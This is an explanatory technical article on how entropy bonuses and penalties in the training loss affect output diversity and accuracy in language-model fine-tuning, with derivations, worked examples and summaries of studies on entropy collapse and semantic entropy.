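# Entropy bonuses and penalties in language-model fine-tuning: their effects on output diversity and correctness

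## What is token-level entropy, and how does it enter a training loss?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program samples the next token from these probabilities. Their Shannon entropy measures how spread out they are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

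After pretraining a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. They can include the entropy in the loss, the number they train the model to minimize. An entropy bonus lowers the loss when the model's choices are more spread out, and an entropy penalty raises it. Researchers have reported more correct answers with each, although they push the model in opposite directions.

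### From logits to text

At each position the network takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt and whatever tokens the answer already has, and returns one real number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits, written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To generate text, a program draws a token from π, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws a special end marker. Every token has some probability at every position because exp(z) is never zero. Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models used in many fine-tuning experiments, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and at a typical position nearly all of them have almost no probability. These unlikely tokens are called the tail.

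Users can also change how spread out the distribution is without any training, by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, and in the limit of zero the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Unlike an entropy term in the training loss, temperature does not change the network's weights.

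### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which at each position of the example answer equals minus the natural logarithm of π, the probability that the model gives to the example's token. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over positions. Each step raises the example token's logit in proportion to 1 − π and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

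The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the example token. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 is on one sensible synonym or spread evenly over a thousand tokens that make no sense there. The entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 3.44 in the second. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) bases its case for an entropy penalty on the loss's failure to distinguish such cases.

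### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than writing a good example. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running unit tests on code. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model samples its own answers and is trained on whether the verifier accepts them.

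*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the field's standard formulation, in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Appending a token to a prefix is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model's token distribution. Entropy therefore has a practical importance that it lacks in supervised fine-tuning. If the distribution has narrowed to a single token at every position, all sampled answers to a prompt are identical, and there is nothing to compare during training.

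The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. For each prompt the current model samples a group of answers, and in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the verifier gives each answer a reward R of 1 or 0. Each answer then receives an advantage, which is its score relative to the group:

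A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In a group of eight answers with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, A. The update is a policy gradient, where the policy, π, is the distribution from which the model samples tokens. It raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to A, or lowers it when A is negative. Leaving the safeguards aside, the loss for a token y is −A ln π(y), which is the cross-entropy loss multiplied by the advantage.

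When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when the answers hardly vary in correctness, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages. A lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65.

GRPO also limits how far the model changes in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with its probability at sampling time, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The original design also adds a KL penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, though according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations drop it. The GRPO literature writes the weight of this penalty as β, which is unrelated to the β of an entropy bonus.

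### Counting correct answers

Researchers mostly report the results of either kind of training as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A training method that makes answers more uniform can leave pass@1 unchanged and still lower pass@8. For example, if one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per problem, the first model reaches 99.6%, while the second stays at 50%.

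Papers also differ in how they compute pass@1. Some decode greedily, and others sample at a fixed temperature and report the fraction of accepted samples. The two scores can differ widely. Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model with plain cross-entropy, and it solved about 49% of a set of school mathematics problems with greedy decoding and about 38% with sampling at a temperature of 0.8. Greedy decoding follows a single path, so its score barely reflects the probability of other paths, which is mostly what an entropy term changes.

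### Entropy and the effective number of options

The token-level entropy at one position is

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The quantity −ln πᵢ is the cross-entropy cost of token i, so H is the average cost of the tokens that the model itself would draw. For a complete response, researchers usually average H over the positions.

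An entropy of H nats is easier to interpret when converted to e^H, the effective number of options. This is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Next-token distribution | H (nats) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| One token with probability 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 shared evenly by 1,000 others | 1.02 | 2.76 |
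| All 151,936 tokens equally likely | 11.93 | 151,936 |

The last row shows the maximum entropy of a distribution over V tokens, ln V, which is about 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of this size.

Dhanakshirur and colleagues use e to the power H, the effective number of tokens, as a stand-in for the support, which is the number of tokens with nonzero probability. Counting the support directly is useless for a language model because the softmax never gives an exact zero, so the count is always V. The effective number behaves like a count in several ways. It is 1 for a certain choice and V for a uniform one, it ignores impossible tokens, and for two independent choices the combined number is the product of the two. But it is a soft count, so it can be much smaller than the support. In the fifth row of the table, 1,001 tokens have nonzero probability and the effective number is below three.

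### The two losses

Write L for the ordinary loss of the task, whether cross-entropy or the GRPO loss, and H for the average entropy over the positions of the response. With an entropy bonus, training minimises

L − βH

and with an entropy penalty it minimises

L + λH

where β and λ are positive numbers that the developer chooses. A larger β favours wider distributions and a larger λ favours narrower ones.

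The sign of the entropy term is easy to confuse for two reasons. Papers on reinforcement learning often state an objective to maximise, in which an entropy bonus has a plus sign. Names can also mislead. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) calls its method a confidence penalty, but the method penalises low entropy with a loss of the form L − βH, so it is an entropy bonus.

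### What the term does to each token

The effect on the model follows from the derivative of H with respect to one logit. Raising zᵢ increases πᵢ and takes probability from all the other tokens. The derivative of πⱼ with respect to zᵢ is πⱼ(1 − πᵢ) when j is i, and −πⱼπᵢ otherwise. Putting this into the entropy formula, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

∂H/∂zᵢ = −πᵢ (ln πᵢ + H)

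The bracket is negative when ln πᵢ < −H, or equivalently when πᵢ < e^(−H). An entropy bonus therefore raises the logit of every token whose probability is below e^(−H) and lowers the logit of every token whose probability is above it. A penalty does the reverse. This threshold equals one divided by the effective number of options, the probability each token would have if that many tokens were equally likely.

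With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.72, and a bonus with β = 1 lowers the first logit by 0.20 and raises the second by the same amount, in units of the learning rate. If the 0.1 is instead spread evenly over a thousand tail tokens, the threshold falls to 0.36 and the bonus lowers the leading token's logit by 0.82, with the matching increase divided among the thousand. The entropy term therefore acts about four times as strongly when the remaining probability is scattered as when it is on a single token. A penalty quickly shrinks a diffuse tail, while a bonus enlarges it.

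The push from an entropy bonus weakens as the distribution nears certainty, and is only 0.007 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. A bonus can therefore slow entropy collapse, the fall of token-level entropy towards zero during training, but it has little effect once the collapse is complete.

A second way to see the direction of the pull uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the uniform distribution u, which gives each token 1/V,

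H = ln V − KL(π‖u)

Since ln V is constant, raising H is the same as moving π towards uniform. For a language model, the uniform distribution is random tokens, so an entropy bonus always pushes the model towards gibberish, and only the task loss counteracts this. If the bonus outweighs the task loss, the model's text becomes incoherent, which is called an entropy explosion. Pereyra and colleagues use the same identity to relate their method to label smoothing, an older technique that trains a classifier towards slightly blurred targets. Label smoothing corresponds to the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(u‖π).

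### A worked example

Suppose that after some prefix, 70% of the example answers continue with one token and 30% with another. If the model gives the first token probability p, the average cross-entropy is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, so minimizing cross-entropy alone reproduces the frequencies in the data. Adding an entropy term to the loss moves the minimum away from 0.7.

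| Loss | Best p | H (nats) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.62 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| Cross-entropy with bonus, β = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.93 |

In the first row, the gradients of the cross-entropy and the entropy penalty with respect to the first logit cancel. Cross-entropy lowers the logit with strength p − 0.7, or 0.11, and the penalty raises it with strength λp(ln p + H), which is also 0.11.

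This calculation ignores which token leads to a correct answer. The penalty raises the probability of the more common continuation. This helps if the 30% continuation starts a careless solution. If it starts a better method that few of the example writers used, the penalty makes that method less likely. If both continuations lead to correct answers, pass@1 is the same whether the more common one has probability 0.81 or 0.64, and only the variety of the model's outputs changes.

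A strong entropy penalty can give the loss a second minimum. At λ = 4 the loss is lowest at p = 0.98, but it also has a local minimum at p = 0.06. Gradient descent that starts with p below about 0.43 converges to the local minimum, where nearly all the probability is on the continuation that the data disfavour. With a large λ, the outcome can therefore depend on the pretrained model's initial probabilities. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tried values of λ up to 8, so λ = 4 is within the range that researchers use.

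### Why the term is cheap

Entropy is popular largely because it is convenient. The network already computes all V logits at every position for the softmax, so computing H takes only one more sum. H is differentiable, so training can follow its gradient directly, and computing it requires no additional samples from the model.

The entropy over whole answers can't be computed exactly, because with Qwen2.5's vocabulary there are about 10^518 possible answers of 100 tokens. It can be estimated by sampling complete answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both this estimator and the token-level one. The token-level estimator has lower variance because it sums over every possible next token instead of relying on the one that was sampled. According to the paper,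 this is why methods that reward entropy commonly use it.

The remaining problem is memory. Computing H requires a full-precision table with one row per response position and one column per vocabulary token. For two responses of 1,024 tokens, one such table takes about 1.2 gigabytes, and computing gradients requires holding several in memory at once. Dhanakshirur and colleagues found this prohibitive for a model with 7 billion parameters, so they process 512 positions at a time, discard the intermediate tables and recompute them for the gradient calculation. This requires one additional pass through the softmax, but the result is numerically identical to the full calculation and the memory for this step no longer grows with the length of the batch.

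### Entropy terms before language models

The entropy bonus comes from reinforcement learning. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used variants of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, to optimise several test functions. One variant also maximised entropy, and it did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks. The entropy term encourages exploration, because a policy that settles early on one action stops trying the others and so stops learning how much reward they give.

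Later algorithms used entropy in two ways. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which can include entropy as an extra term in the loss, as in L − βH. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) made entropy part of the goal, so that the agent maximises expected reward and entropy together. The Garage library, documented in *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, lets users choose either form. An entropy term in the loss widens the distribution at the states the agent has visited. Adding entropy to the reward at each step also gives an action credit for leading to later states where the policy's entropy is high.

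The entropy penalty originated separately, in classification with few labels. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a small labelled set and many unlabelled examples, and penalized entropy on the unlabelled ones. They argued that unlabelled data are informative only if the classes are well separated, in which case a good classifier should be confident almost everywhere. In their first tests, on artificial data in 50 dimensions, the penalty reduced the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had all the labels. The method helped to the extent that confident predictions were also correct, and when they built data whose clusters had nothing to do with the labels, their tuning procedure set the penalty close to zero.

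Pereyra and colleagues then applied the bonus to supervised learning to keep networks from becoming overconfident. On a standard test of word prediction, a bonus with β = 2 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 78.4 to 74.7. In machine translation, the bonus alone raised quality by about one point, but it added almost nothing when combined with dropout, a common regulariser that switches off random parts of the network during training. They also observed that exploration matters early in reinforcement learning, whereas overconfidence sets in late in supervised learning. This suggests, for supervised learning, a bonus that starts weak and grows.

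All of these networks learned their task more or less from scratch, whereas a language model already has most of its abilities when fine-tuning begins. Agarwal and colleagues give this as their reason for reversing the sign of the entropy term. They argue that an untrained agent needs to explore, but a capable pretrained model may do better by putting more probability on the answers it already favours.

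## Does token-level entropy measure how varied whole answers are?

Token-level entropy describes the choice of a single token. Developers who put it in a loss usually care about semantic diversity, which is how much whole answers differ in meaning, whatever their wording, when the model is asked the same question many times. An exact formula links token entropies to the entropy of whole answers, but training code departs from it in several ways. Even the exact entropy of whole answers treats a change in wording the same as a change in meaning.

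### The chain rule

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its cost, −ln π(y), is the sum of the costs of its tokens. Averaging over the answers that the model itself would write gives

H(answer) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T]

Here Hₜ is the token-level entropy at position t, T is the length of the answer, and E is the average over answers sampled from the model. For a fixed prefix, the average negative log-probability of the next token is by definition the entropy at that prefix, so the equation can use entropies in place of negative log-probabilities. The equation is the chain rule for entropy.

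The length T varies from answer to answer, but the formula still holds if the end marker counts as a token. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, proved that the expected sum equals the joint entropy of an answer's length and its text. The expected sum is therefore the uncertainty about the answer's length plus the uncertainty about its text given that length.

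In their measurements, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 126 nats of total entropy per programming prompt. That is the same entropy as a uniform choice among e^126, or about 10^55, programs, most of which could differ only in variable names, comments and layout.

### Two estimators

For N sampled answers, the two estimators that Agarwal and colleagues describe are:

Trajectory-level: −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ ln π(yₜ)

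Token-level: (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ Hₜ

The outer sum runs over the sampled answers and the inner sum over positions. The two estimators have the same expected value when the answers come from the current model.

The token-level and trajectory-level estimators differ in noise. Suppose an answer has 100 positions, each with two possible tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 regardless of the earlier tokens. The true entropy is 32.5 nats. From a single answer, the token-level estimator gives exactly this value, while the trajectory-level estimator has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats because it depends on how many unlikely tokens were sampled.

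### Where training departs from the formula

The chain rule sums token entropies to get the entropy of whole answers, but most training code averages them over positions. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason in *DSDR*, a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning, which is that a longer answer accumulates more entropy just by having more tokens, so a bonus on the sum would partly reward length. But if a model appends 30 fully predictable tokens to a 30-token answer, the average halves even though the model can still write as many different answers as before.

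Average token-level entropy also depends on the method of averaging. Cheng and colleagues imagine a model that writes a two-word essay half the time, choosing each word from 100 options, and a ten-word essay the other half, choosing each word from two. Averaging the entropy within each essay and then across essays gives about 14 effective options per word. Pooling all the words gives about 4, because most words belong to the long, predictable essays.

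An answer's total entropy and its average entropy per token can move in opposite directions. When Cheng and colleagues compared stories written by Gemma-3-12B before and after instruction tuning, the effective number of options per token fell from 8.7 to 2.2, but total entropy rose from 692 to 892 nats because the tuned model's stories were longer. Those figures count only the 100 most likely tokens at each position. With 5,000 tokens, the increase in total entropy was about 4%, which is within the margin of error.

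A second departure is in the source of the prefixes. The chain rule requires prefixes sampled from the model, but supervised fine-tuning, as in the loss of Dhanakshirur and colleagues, takes them from the example answers. Suppose the model starts its answer with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. After A it picks evenly among 1,000 continuations, and after B only one continuation is possible. The entropy over whole answers is 6.5 nats. If the example answer starts with B, the measured entropy is only 0.33 nats, because the loss never includes the position after A, where almost all of the spread occurs.

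In reinforcement learning, a slightly older version of the model usually writes the prefixes. Wan and colleagues partly correct for this by weighting each next token by an importance ratio, its new probability divided by its old one, but they don't reweight the prefixes. Small changes compound over a long prefix. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole prefix becomes about 145 times as likely.

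The last departure is in the gradient. Changing the weights alters the entropy of whole answers by two routes, because it changes the distribution at each prefix and also changes how often the model reaches that prefix:

∇H(answer) = E[Σₜ ∇Hₜ] + E[Σₜ Hₜ ∇ ln π(prefix at t)]

Ordinary training code differentiates Hₜ at the prefixes it has, so it computes only the first term. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) calls this the naive entropy bonus. The paper's proper version also counts the entropy of later steps, as soft actor-critic does. On Atari games, reinforcement learning with this version did as well as or slightly better than the standard versions.

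Suppose a model's first token is A or B, with one possible answer after A and eight equally likely answers after B. Acting alone, the naive bonus pushes the first choice to 50–50, which gives whole answers an entropy of 1.73 nats. The maximum is 2.20 nats, reached when all nine answers are equally likely, which requires choosing A only one time in nine.

This decomposition also helps explain why, as Agarwal and colleagues report, the two estimators lead to different behavior in training despite measuring the same thing. One of their methods differentiates the token entropies directly, which gives the first term of the gradient with its sign reversed. Another uses the negative sum of token entropies as a reward in reinforcement learning, which gives only the second term. Using the log-probability of the whole answer as the reward gives both.

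### Eight synonyms or eight methods

Even a perfect estimate of whole-answer entropy may not measure the kind of variety a developer wants. Consider two models that answer the same mathematics problem in 100 tokens. One always gives the same solution, but at three places it picks evenly among eight synonyms. The other picks evenly among eight solution methods with its first token, which determines every later token.

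| | Synonym model | Method model |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely answers | 512 | 8 |
| Entropy of the whole answer (nats) | 6.24 | 2.08 |
| Average token-level entropy (nats) | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Entropy over solution methods (nats) | 0 | 2.08 |

By any measure built from token entropy, the synonym model is three times as varied as the method model, but it offers no variety in how the problem is solved. This matters in reinforcement learning with a verifier. A group of eight samples from the synonym model is all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero. Eight samples from the method model cover about five methods on average, so if some methods work and others fail, training can compare right answers with wrong ones.

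The general relation is another use of the chain rule. Each answer has one meaning, so

H(answer) = H(meaning) + H(wording, given the meaning)

The synonym model has all its entropy in the second term, and the method model has all of it in the first. Token-level entropy measures only the sum of the two terms.

In real models, token entropy seems to reflect differences in meaning at some points in an answer and only differences in wording at others. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that token entropy during reinforcement learning is high at the start and end of responses and lower in between. When the researchers replaced high-entropy tokens late in the response, accuracy barely changed, and they infer that the options there differ little in meaning. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that entropy bonuses in general add local randomness without producing distinct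 lines of reasoning.

### Measuring spread over meanings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, apart from differences in wording. The method samples several answers to a prompt, groups the ones that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group and computes the Shannon entropy over the groups.

The grouping uses a second model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and two answers share a group if each implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does this with a published classifier and requires a probability above 0.5 in both directions. It then uses the share of samples in each group as the group's probability. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, equivalent to about 2.5 equally likely meanings.

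The main drawback of semantic entropy is the extra computation. Token entropy needs only one answer, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out, and the model has already computed the necessary probabilities. Semantic entropy needs several complete answers, and comparing every pair among ten of them in both directions takes 90 calls to the classifier. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, estimates that it takes five to ten times as much computation overall as one answer. The grouping step also has no gradient, so semantic entropy can't be used in a loss the way H can, although some reinforcement-learning methods reward a related quantity.

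In mathematics, a version that takes less computation groups answers by their final result. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) applied it to 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models and found that the entropy over results dropped after reinforcement learning at every level of difficulty. But this measure is coarse, and the method model above would score zero because all eight correct methods give the same number.

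Semantic entropy also depends heavily on how answers are grouped. Liu, an independent researcher, sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions from a tuned model. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by overlapping word pairs, and for 79% when Liu used embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between semantic entropy and measures of surface variety changed considerably across models and datasets. The paper's explanation, that the measures capture different things, is plausible, but noise in the grouping would also make the correlations vary.

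Two studies measured both kinds of entropy on the same models and found that they do not always change together. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with a verifier raised the average token-level entropy of some models while lowering the entropy over their final answers.

Liu followed one model through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Token-level entropy fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after the first stage and 0.78 after the second, about two thirds of its original value. Over the same stages, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% and then 4%. Liu calls this a collapse of diversity, which seems too strong for this model, since 96% of the questions still had at least two groups. The increase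 was much larger for Qwen3-14B, from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the tuned one.

### Counting options, and the Rényi family

A more direct idea is to count the options instead of weighing them, which gives the support size. Dhanakshirur and colleagues start from it because a model whose support contains only correct answers can't be wrong. They connect it to entropy through a family of measures with an order α:

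S_α = (Σᵢ πᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

The logarithm of S_α is the Rényi entropy of order α. As α approaches 0, S_α approaches the support size, and as α approaches 1, it approaches e^H, the effective number of options. Lower orders give unlikely tokens more weight relative to the leading ones. The table compares two distributions that both assign probability 0.9 to the leading token.

| Order α | Other 0.1 on one token | Other 0.1 spread over 1,000 tokens |
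|---|---|---|
| 0 (support size) | 2 | 1,001 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 120 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1.38 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.23 |

The two distributions look almost the same at order 2 but differ by a factor of 75 at order 0.5. Dhanakshirur and colleagues nevertheless found accuracy gains at every order they tried from 0.5 to 2.

Support size is useless for whole answers, as it is for single tokens, because the softmax gives every string of tokens that ends within the length limit a nonzero chance. Wu and colleagues therefore replace it with "empirical support", the set of questions on which at least one of a fixed number of samples passes the verifier. This set depends on the number of samples. A question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has about a 3% chance of entering the set with 256 samples and a 56% chance with 8,192.

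Another advantage of Shannon entropy is that the simple chain rule holds only for α = 1, so adding up token-level Rényi entropies of another order doesn't give the Rényi entropy of the whole answer. The proof behind the penalty, by Dhanakshirur and colleagues, doesn't quite match their main experiments. It concerns distributions over whole answers, with α shrinking towards zero as the data grow, while the experiments penalize token-level entropy at order 1.

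### Does a nat of entropy buy more diversity after fine-tuning?

Cheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether token-level entropy measures how varied whole answers are. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on 100 prompts for each of four tasks: mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each model wrote 100 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.

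The study covered 2,400 combinations of prompt and model. For each one, the researchers computed the entropy rate, which is the average entropy per token, and a semantic diversity score from 0 to 1, which is the average distance between the embeddings of its 100 answers. They then fitted a regression that predicts diversity from the entropy rate, whether the model was tuned, and the interaction between the two. The regression controls for task, prompt, model family and answer length, and allows length to have a curved effect.

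Answers were more diverse in meaning where token choices were more uncertain, with a coefficient of 0.688 for the entropy rate. The interaction with fine-tuning had a coefficient of 1.323, which makes the slope for tuned models 2.011, nearly three times as steep. These figures are log-odds per standard deviation of the entropy rate. From a diversity score of 0.30, an increase of one standard deviation corresponds to a score of 0.46 for a base model and 0.76 for a tuned one. At the same entropy rate and length, tuned models started from a lower level of diversity, with a coefficient of −0.325.

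Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganizes uncertainty rather than simply removing it, and that tuned models produce more semantic diversity per unit of token uncertainty. In terms of the identity above, a larger share of their remaining entropy would come from differences in meaning rather than wording.

The positive link is robust, but the size of the difference between tuned and base models is less so. With other embeddings, another diversity score or example answers in the prompt, the slope for tuned models was about three to five times that for base models. The check that most closely measures variation among whole answers replaced embeddings with a form of semantic entropy, using a language model to judge which answers were equivalent. In that check, the ratio fell to 1.7.

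It also found that when different models answered the same prompt, a higher entropy rate went with more semantic entropy. Across prompts, however, the estimated slope was negative, and clearly more negative for tuned models. Models' answers therefore do not necessarily differ more on prompts where the models are less certain of their tokens.

The steeper slope could also come from the tuned models' lower entropy. Across tasks, the tuned models had between 1.04 and 3.07 effective options per token, and the base models had between 1.23 and 9.49. If diversity rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, a straight line fitted to the tuned models would be steeper for that reason alone. The regression allows a curve for length but only a straight line for the entropy rate, so it can't rule this out.

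### When the proxy is good enough

Token-level entropy is most reliable as a warning of collapse. Entropy over meanings can't exceed the entropy of whole answers, so if the token entropies add up to nearly zero, the answers must be nearly identical in wording and meaning. The per-token average can be misleading, because 0.02 nats per token looks like collapse but adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough for hundreds of millions of different answers.

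Token-level entropy is also reasonable for comparing similar models on the same prompts when their answers have similar lengths. Cheng and colleagues found a consistent positive link in this kind of comparison. Wu and colleagues' results show that token-level entropy is a poor guide for comparing different prompts, or the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

Token-level entropy is harder to justify as a training target. Cheng and colleagues call their study descriptive, and none of their models was trained to raise or lower its entropy. Such training could easily change the link between entropy and meaning. Suppose a model can choose between a method that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting evenly between them, instead of always using the better one, adds 0.69 nats of entropy and lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. Splitting evenly between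 two synonyms also adds 0.69 nats but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the verifier accepts both wordings. An entropy bonus rewards both equally, so reinforcement learning will tend to add entropy where it makes the least difference to the answer.

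## Why does training narrow what a model says?

Reinforcement learning with a verifier usually lowers token-level entropy even when the loss contains no entropy term. Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's outputs, but it pulls them towards the example answers, while reinforcement learning narrows them around the model's own samples. Entropy often falls fast enough during reinforcement learning to count as entropy collapse, and researchers disagree about which tokens cause the collapse and how much harm it does.

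### How fast entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned) on mathematics and coding problems with verifiers. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. The researchers sampled eight answers for each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty.

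In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training changed both very little.

### A formula for accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one curve described the relation between accuracy and entropy in all of these runs:

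R = −a·e^H + b

In the formula R = b − a·e^H, R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average token-level entropy on training prompts, and a and b are coefficients fitted to each run. Accuracy therefore falls linearly as e^H, the effective number of options per token, grows. At H = 0 the formula gives R = b − a, which the researchers interpret as the ceiling the model reaches when its entropy falls to zero.

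Suppose a model scores 30% when its entropy is 0.4 nats and 40% when its entropy has fallen to 0.2. Those two points give a = 0.37 and b = 0.85, so the ceiling is 48%. A straight line in H through the same points would reach 50% at zero entropy, so the exponential form makes little difference at such low entropies.

When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9% on mathematics and 1.2% on code. The error for the final score was 0.5% on mathematics and 1.9% on code. Three different reinforcement-learning algorithms gave the same curve for the same model, but the coefficients depended on the training data and the model's size. They changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so small models could be used to forecast results for larger ones.

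The researchers caution that the relation may not be universal, because teams that used other models, or trained on answers from outside the current model, saw different entropy patterns. The ceiling also applies only if entropy runs out. The close fit does not show that losing entropy makes a model more accurate, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly and then level off together, and a curve with two free coefficients can describe many such pairs.

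### Why entropy falls

The explanation starts at a single prefix. Training changes each logit zᵢ by a small amount Δzᵢ, and the resulting change in entropy is approximately the sum of each logit's change times the entropy's derivative with respect to that logit:

ΔH ≈ −Σᵢ πᵢ (ln πᵢ + H) Δzᵢ

Since the average of ln π over the model's own choices is −H, the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. Weighting this deviation by πᵢ, multiplying it by the logit change and adding up gives a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

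ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz)

Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely.

The next step is to find Δz. If the model samples a token y with advantage A, a policy-gradient step with learning rate η adds ηA(1 − π_y) to that token's logit and subtracts ηAπᵢ from every other logit. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, the change is Δzᵢ = ηπᵢAᵢ, where Aᵢ is the average advantage of answers that continue with token i. This gives

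ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, πA)

So entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. The derivation assumes that every prefix has its own logits. In a real network all prefixes share weights, so a change at one prefix affects others.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model chooses among tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. The table shows the effect of one update with a learning rate of 0.5 and an advantage of +1 or −1.

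| Sampled token and advantage | New probabilities | H (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely token (0.7), +1 | 0.747, 0.166, 0.087 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Rare token (0.1), +1 | 0.594, 0.218, 0.189 | 0.96 | +0.15 |
| Likely token (0.7), −1 | 0.649, 0.238, 0.113 | 0.87 | +0.07 |
| Rare token (0.1), −1 | 0.777, 0.173, 0.050 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same four cases in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*. Rewarding a likely token or punishing a rare one lowers entropy, and the other two combinations raise it.

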